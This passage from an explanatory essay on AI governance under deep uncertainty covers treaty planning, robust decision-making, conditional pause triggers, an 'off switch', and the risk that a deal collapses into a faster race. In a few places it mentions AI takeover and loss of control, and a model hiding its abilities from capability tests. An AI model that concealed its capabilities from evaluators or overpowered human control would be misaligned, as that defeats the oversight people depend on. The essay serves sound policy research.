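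Even a version that applies only to severe dangers can conflict with other sensible rules. Suppose two policies each have a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. The first also has an 80 percent chance of prosperity and a 10 percent chance of stagnation, while the second has a 10 percent chance of prosperity and an 80 percent chance of stagnation. Under one formal version of the principle, neither policy rules out the other because they are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, even though the first is obviously better. Stewart, extending work by Martin Peterson, proves that this conflict remains even when people can't compare all the probabilities or values involved. A defender can resolve this example by dropping the clause about equally likely catastrophes and letting other considerations decide, but Stewart proves a second conflict for a version without that clause.

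### Whether a government could understand enough to sign

A leader without a reliable probability could instead ask whether they understand the arguments well enough to take responsibility for the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to check. The decision-maker has to understand the argument about safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering.

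Experts first write down why the available understanding is sufficient. They check that the argument is consistent and rests on evidence, that its simplifications are "true enough" for the purpose, and that it fits what people in other fields know. The decision-maker then must show they can reason about the case, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. They can rely on someone else's understanding but must say why that trust is justified.

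Barrett and colleagues tried most of this on an imaginary robotics company and then sketched how it would apply to a much harder case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. They propose a treaty under which countries would neither build it nor allow work that materially advances toward it. Barrett and colleagues divide the book's main argument into four claims:

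- Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
- A system produced this way would not share the goal of human survival.
- It could overpower human control.
- The first lethal failure would be final.

Even if all four are true, a government deciding whether to sign must also accept that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for these two claims far less fully. The proposal also leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI, steps a country could take alone, and other training methods that might produce safer systems. The evidence that AI has become more capable with more computing power and data doesn't prove that the trend will continue to superintelligence.

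Barrett and colleagues could set out the argument and the objections to it, but suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious ones. They ran out of time before writing the statement in which a decision-maker would show their own understanding, so their trial leaves open whether a head of government could understand enough to sign. The trial does help show which parts of the case need more work.

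They place superintelligence in the last of their four groups, systems with no predecessors and no mature theory. Regulators often approve designs that nobody has built, but they can compare those designs with similar machines. With superintelligence, nobody can check either the answer or the argument against experience. People can only judge the quality of the reasoning, much as scientists do in peer review. Trust in experts is also harder to justify, because nobody has expertise in a system that doesn't exist.

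For such cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as developing or deploying a system gradually. This is sensible if people can survive their mistakes and learn from them, but the book's fourth claim is that they could not. A leader who accepts that claim would have to learn from weaker systems and stop before the dangerous ones, without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

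If leaders must understand the consequences of signing the treaty, they must also understand those of refusing it. A leader who waits until every doubt about the treaty is gone allows AI development to continue, and should be able to explain why that is safe enough. Barrett and colleagues note that a government could reverse either decision, by withdrawing from the treaty or by signing later. But a country that withdrew might find that rivals outside the treaty were too far ahead to catch, and signing later would help only if nobody had built superintelligence in the meantime.

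## Making plans that still help if governance fails

People who disagree about a treaty's chances can still work out what would make a plan for it fail, then change the plan to make it less vulnerable. Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, a method for doing this with computer models, after long arguments about combat simulations that nobody could check. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict the war, and the modelers declined. Supporters of the method think this was the wrong test, because a model that can't predict a war may still help a commander decide which forces to bring.

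The method has four steps:

1. List the uncertainties, the possible policies and the measures of success, and build a model of how they are connected.
2. Run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Find the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it does well enough.
4. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, and repeat.

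An early study at RAND compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. The researchers used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures. All matched economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise, a tax combined with subsidies did better. The combination was more robust because it did only slightly worse than the tax alone in some futures and much better in the rest. The researchers then ran a computer search for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none.

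People with different views of climate damage could use these results without first settling their disagreement. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that such methods could repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public.

### Testing a treaty plan against eight futures

A very small version for an AI treaty might have three uncertainties: whether leaders become alarmed in time, whether working verification exists by then, and whether good domestic safeguards could keep AI under control without a treaty. With two possible answers to each, there are eight futures. Suppose countries reach an effective treaty whenever leaders are alarmed and verification exists.

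| Plan | Futures in which it does well enough |
|---|---|
| Campaign for a treaty | 2 of 8 |
| Campaign and develop verification now | 4 of 8 |
| Campaign, develop verification and strengthen domestic safeguards | 6 of 8 |

In two futures, the campaign alone fails only because nobody has built the means of verification, so the planner adds that work to the plan. In the four failures that remain, leaders never become alarmed, so better verification can't help, but domestic safeguards prevent failure in two of them. For the last two, the planner can look for measures that need neither alarmed leaders nor working safeguards. The expanded plan succeeds in six of the eight futures, but this doesn't mean a 75 percent chance of success, because nobody has said how likely each future is.

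Another assumption in the model is that alarm and verification are enough for a deal. Friedman's objection to Plan A was that two frightened governments might still find no terms they could both accept. If we add this possibility as a fourth uncertainty, the best plan does well in only 10 of 16 futures. Running the original model more times would not reveal this objection to a planner who had never thought of it.

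The method's main weakness for AI governance is the lack of data to test a model against. The climate model had to reproduce fifty years of data on growth and energy use, but nobody has similar data on how an American president and a Chinese leader respond to the approach of superintelligence. A model of their behavior is therefore a guess. Ten thousand runs would all rest on that guess, so they may look like stronger evidence than they are.

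Work on AI governance has mostly adopted the idea of testing policies against several futures, but not the computer search. *Rebooting AI governance*, a post on LessWrong, proposes the full method. Simulated governments, companies and users would each follow their own rules, and a computer would look for policies that did well across tens of thousands of scenarios. The author calls the sketch of the models "very rough and preliminary". *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, describes five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, that officials can use to test policies by hand. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that rules for governments' own use of AI should not depend on a single forecast of progress through 2030. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) asks for versions of its scenario that vary the assumptions.

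Even a crude model can help identify what a plan depends on, but it is much less useful for showing that the plan is safe.

### Deciding in advance when to act

Analysts often make a policy more robust by making it adaptive. An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, what signs to watch for, and what to do if they appear. In the climate study, the government would end a technology subsidy once the technology reached a set market share, or if its share was still below a lower threshold after a set number of years. The carbon tax would rise every year but return to its starting level in a recession.

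Planners can choose which warning signs to watch for by finding the assumptions that would ruin the plan if they were false. For example, a treaty that limits computing power depends on developers needing a lot of it. The warning sign would be a small training run that produced a model as capable as a frontier model. Governments could hedge now by developing other ways to monitor AI research.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty. Countries would agree now to oversee all AI development above a threshold of computing power, but would stop a project only if it proved too dangerous. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. They would examine models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk from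 loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the member states would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would need both the United States and China.

Governments may find this easier to sign than an immediate halt, because they don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is. A government that sees little danger can sign expecting few pauses, while a more worried one gets a way to stop. But signing may only postpone their disagreement until an institute has to decide about a particular model.

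The treaty uses computing power, which is fairly easy to measure, to decide which models need oversight. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed still put the threshold anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The trigger for a pause, "unacceptable risk", has no numerical definition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, set a goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. Tests of AI models can't yet support such a figure. Small changes to a prompt can change the results, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

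### What makes a trigger usable

The United States and China both have to accept the measurement. An institute might get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so each government would have to accept the other country's findings about that country's models.

The sign also has to appear early enough to act on. If institutes need two months to confirm a warning and governments need four to enforce a pause, a sign that appears three months before the danger is too late.

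A trigger can also fail by going off too often. Suppose one model in 50 is truly dangerous, and a test flags 95 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 19 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so only 16 percent of the alarms are real. If governments have to order about six expensive pauses for every one that was needed, they may stop ordering them. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Luca Righetti to start from evidence that would clearly persuade officials, such as a randomized trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Few people could dismiss a positive result, but such a trial might take too long.

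The rule must also cover unclear evidence. An inconclusive test lets the developer continue if officials have to prove that a model is dangerous, but stops the project if the developer has to prove that it is safe. The conditional treaty is ambiguous about who has to prove what. It says that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does, and an inconclusive test would meet neither condition.

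Several triggers can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers report at regular intervals, whenever computing power passes a threshold, and whenever they detect worrying capabilities. A scheduled report comes due even if a model has hidden its abilities, and a capability test may catch a dangerous model that needed little computing power. Technical staff, as well as leaders, could start an emergency pause.

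None of this guarantees that anyone will act. Even if a trigger is written into law, a later legislature can repeal it. Scholefield and colleagues also expect that people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm, so they want to require companies to report incidents.

### Preparing for an opening that may never come

Preparation has option value when it gives people a choice later without committing them now. Examples include a treaty draft kept ready for a crisis and working verification. Suppose again that a political opening has a 10 percent chance of coming, and that a strict deal is impossible without one. If having verification ready raises the chance of a deal in an opening from 20 to 60 percent, it raises the overall chance of a deal from 2 to 6 percent.

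The benefit of preparing in advance depends on how long an opening would last. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. If work started only when an opening came and leaders' interest faded after six months, nobody could build the technology in time. But if half of all openings would last long enough to build it after they began, preparing in advance would add only 2 points.

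The prepared deal also has to be good. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could use up political will and the leader's head start, and leave the world with more computing power for a later race. If a quarter of the extra deals did as much harm as the others did good, the net gain from the 4 points would be only 3 − 1 = 2. According to the post, a simple slowdown would still probably be better than nothing.

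*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) similarly argues for preparing to halt AI development. It calls the technical, legal and institutional means of halting an "off switch", and recommends that governments build it before there is enough political will to use it. The off switch would include ways to find and monitor computing power, authority to enforce restrictions, and emergency plans. If countries later decided to halt, they would stop frontier development until they had good reason to think it could resume safely, which might take decades.

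Barnett and Scher compare this path with three others. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Under a light-touch approach, private companies continue much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, countries advance slowly because each fears that rivals would damage its projects. They rate the risks as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship |
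|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and the first row gives the risks if countries carry out a halt. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately, as a drawback. Someone who expects a halt to fail should therefore also consider what an off switch would do in the other three scenarios.

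Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and international instability, so even people who think alignment is easy have a reason to build it. It could also help a government halt a national AI project that became too dangerous. A balance based on sabotage is stable only if countries can see each other's projects, and monitoring would make that easier. But a government could also use the same tools to keep AI for itself.

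Lifland's figures imply that a treaty would lower the risk of an AI takeover by 47 percentage points, so raising the chance of a treaty by 4 points lowers that risk by about 1.9 points. Suppose the off switch also lowers the risk by half a point if there is no treaty, which has a 94 percent chance. That adds almost 0.5 points, so about a fifth of the total benefit comes from futures without a treaty.

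### Dividing effort between a treaty and its alternatives

Spending usually has diminishing returns, because people fund the best opportunities first. Suppose a funder has $4 million, and each further million lowers the risk of catastrophe by these amounts, in hundredths of a percentage point:

| | Treaty work | Domestic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 10 | 8 |
| Second million | 7 | 6 |
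| Third million | 5 | 4 |
| Fourth million | 3 | 2 |

Spending everything on treaty work gives 25, spending everything on domestic safeguards gives 20, and spending $2 million on each gives 31. Each million should go where it adds the most, given what other people have already spent. A donor with only $1 million therefore doesn't need to split it. If others have already given $2 million to treaty work and nothing to domestic safeguards, the donor should choose domestic safeguards, where the next million adds 8, compared with 5 for treaty work.

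Splitting the budget can be the worst choice when a project is useless until it is finished. Suppose a verification system costs $4 million and adds 40 only once it is complete. Spending the whole budget on it gives 40, while dividing the money equally between it and domestic safeguards leaves the system unfinished and gives only the 14 from the safeguards.

Work that helps with or without a treaty is a good place to start. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo recommends chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, more AI expertise in government, and devices that can verify what a data center is doing. All of these could support domestic regulation or a later treaty.

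Other hedges make the treaty less likely. A government that prepares to race in case talks fail gives its rival a reason to expect a race. Suppose a deal has a 20 percent chance and would add 47 points of safety, for an expected gain of 9.4 points. Preparing to race would add 5 points if there is no deal, but would lower the chance of a deal to *d*. The expected gain is then

47d + 5(1 − d) = 5 + 42d

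This is more than 9.4 only if *d* is above about 10.5 percent, so the hedge is a mistake if it halves the chance of a deal. If the deal had only a 5 percent chance to begin with, the hedge would be worth making even if it ruled out a deal. Two governments that both consider a deal unlikely can therefore each have good reason to hedge, even if hedging makes a deal impossible. The 5 points also overstate the hedge's benefit if the main danger is losing control of AI.

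Security helps under most plans, but it can undermine one in which governments restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Barnett and Scher point out that this plan needs projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but not rival governments. If a company made its models impossible to steal or damage, the threat of sabotage would no longer restrain its country.

### Returning to the starting position

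A deal that collapses can also leave its members worse off than before. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. If a Plan A agreement ended too, the race would resume with all the computing power countries had added in the meantime.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, calculates how much faster that race could be. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make the jump to superintelligence about five times as fast. A jump that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 (5<sup>2</sup> = 25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (5<sup>4</sup> = 625 times). Larsen estimates that a tenfold change in computing power changes the speed of the jump by a factor of about six, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8, so the jump in 2033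 would take between about six days and a month.

Plan A would make the buildup reversible. It would place each country's new data centers where the rival could destroy them, and use chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted messages. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal. In 2040, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States. If the two countries destroyed everything outside storage, China would have a tenth as much as the United States, about the same ratio as before the deal.

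The spread of knowledge is harder to reverse. Plan A makes AI research public, so China would still have the best algorithms after the data centers were gone. A country that had secretly broken the deal might also have copied its newest model elsewhere before losing its chips.

Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, a country does not attack because it expects the other side to strike back. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a violation. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centers and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. To prevent the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. One possible fix is to let reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval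 when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

Whether the deal is still worth making depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent with no deal, 2 percent if a deal holds, and 30 percent if it collapses into a faster race. A pessimist's figures are 80, 20 and 90 percent. With the 48 percent chance of deal decline within ten years that Friedman reports, and if every decline restarted the race, the risk with a deal would be

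Optimist: 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 30 ≈ 15 percent

Pessimist: 0.52 × 20 + 0.48 × 90 ≈ 54 percent

The deal raises the optimist's risk by about half and lowers the pessimist's by about a third. The optimist should support it only if the chance of collapse is below about 29 percent, and the pessimist only if it is below about 86 percent.

Davidson leans toward the opposite order, in which governments would first freeze the growth of computing power and let AI improve slowly through better software. They could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but if they started by adding chips, they would have to destroy valuable data centers to change course. The drawbacks are that secret projects can copy software more easily than hardware, and that smaller, more efficient systems may reason in ways people cannot read. Davidson is unsure which order is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A. Larsen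 wants someone to develop a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power, which might also be easier to enforce.
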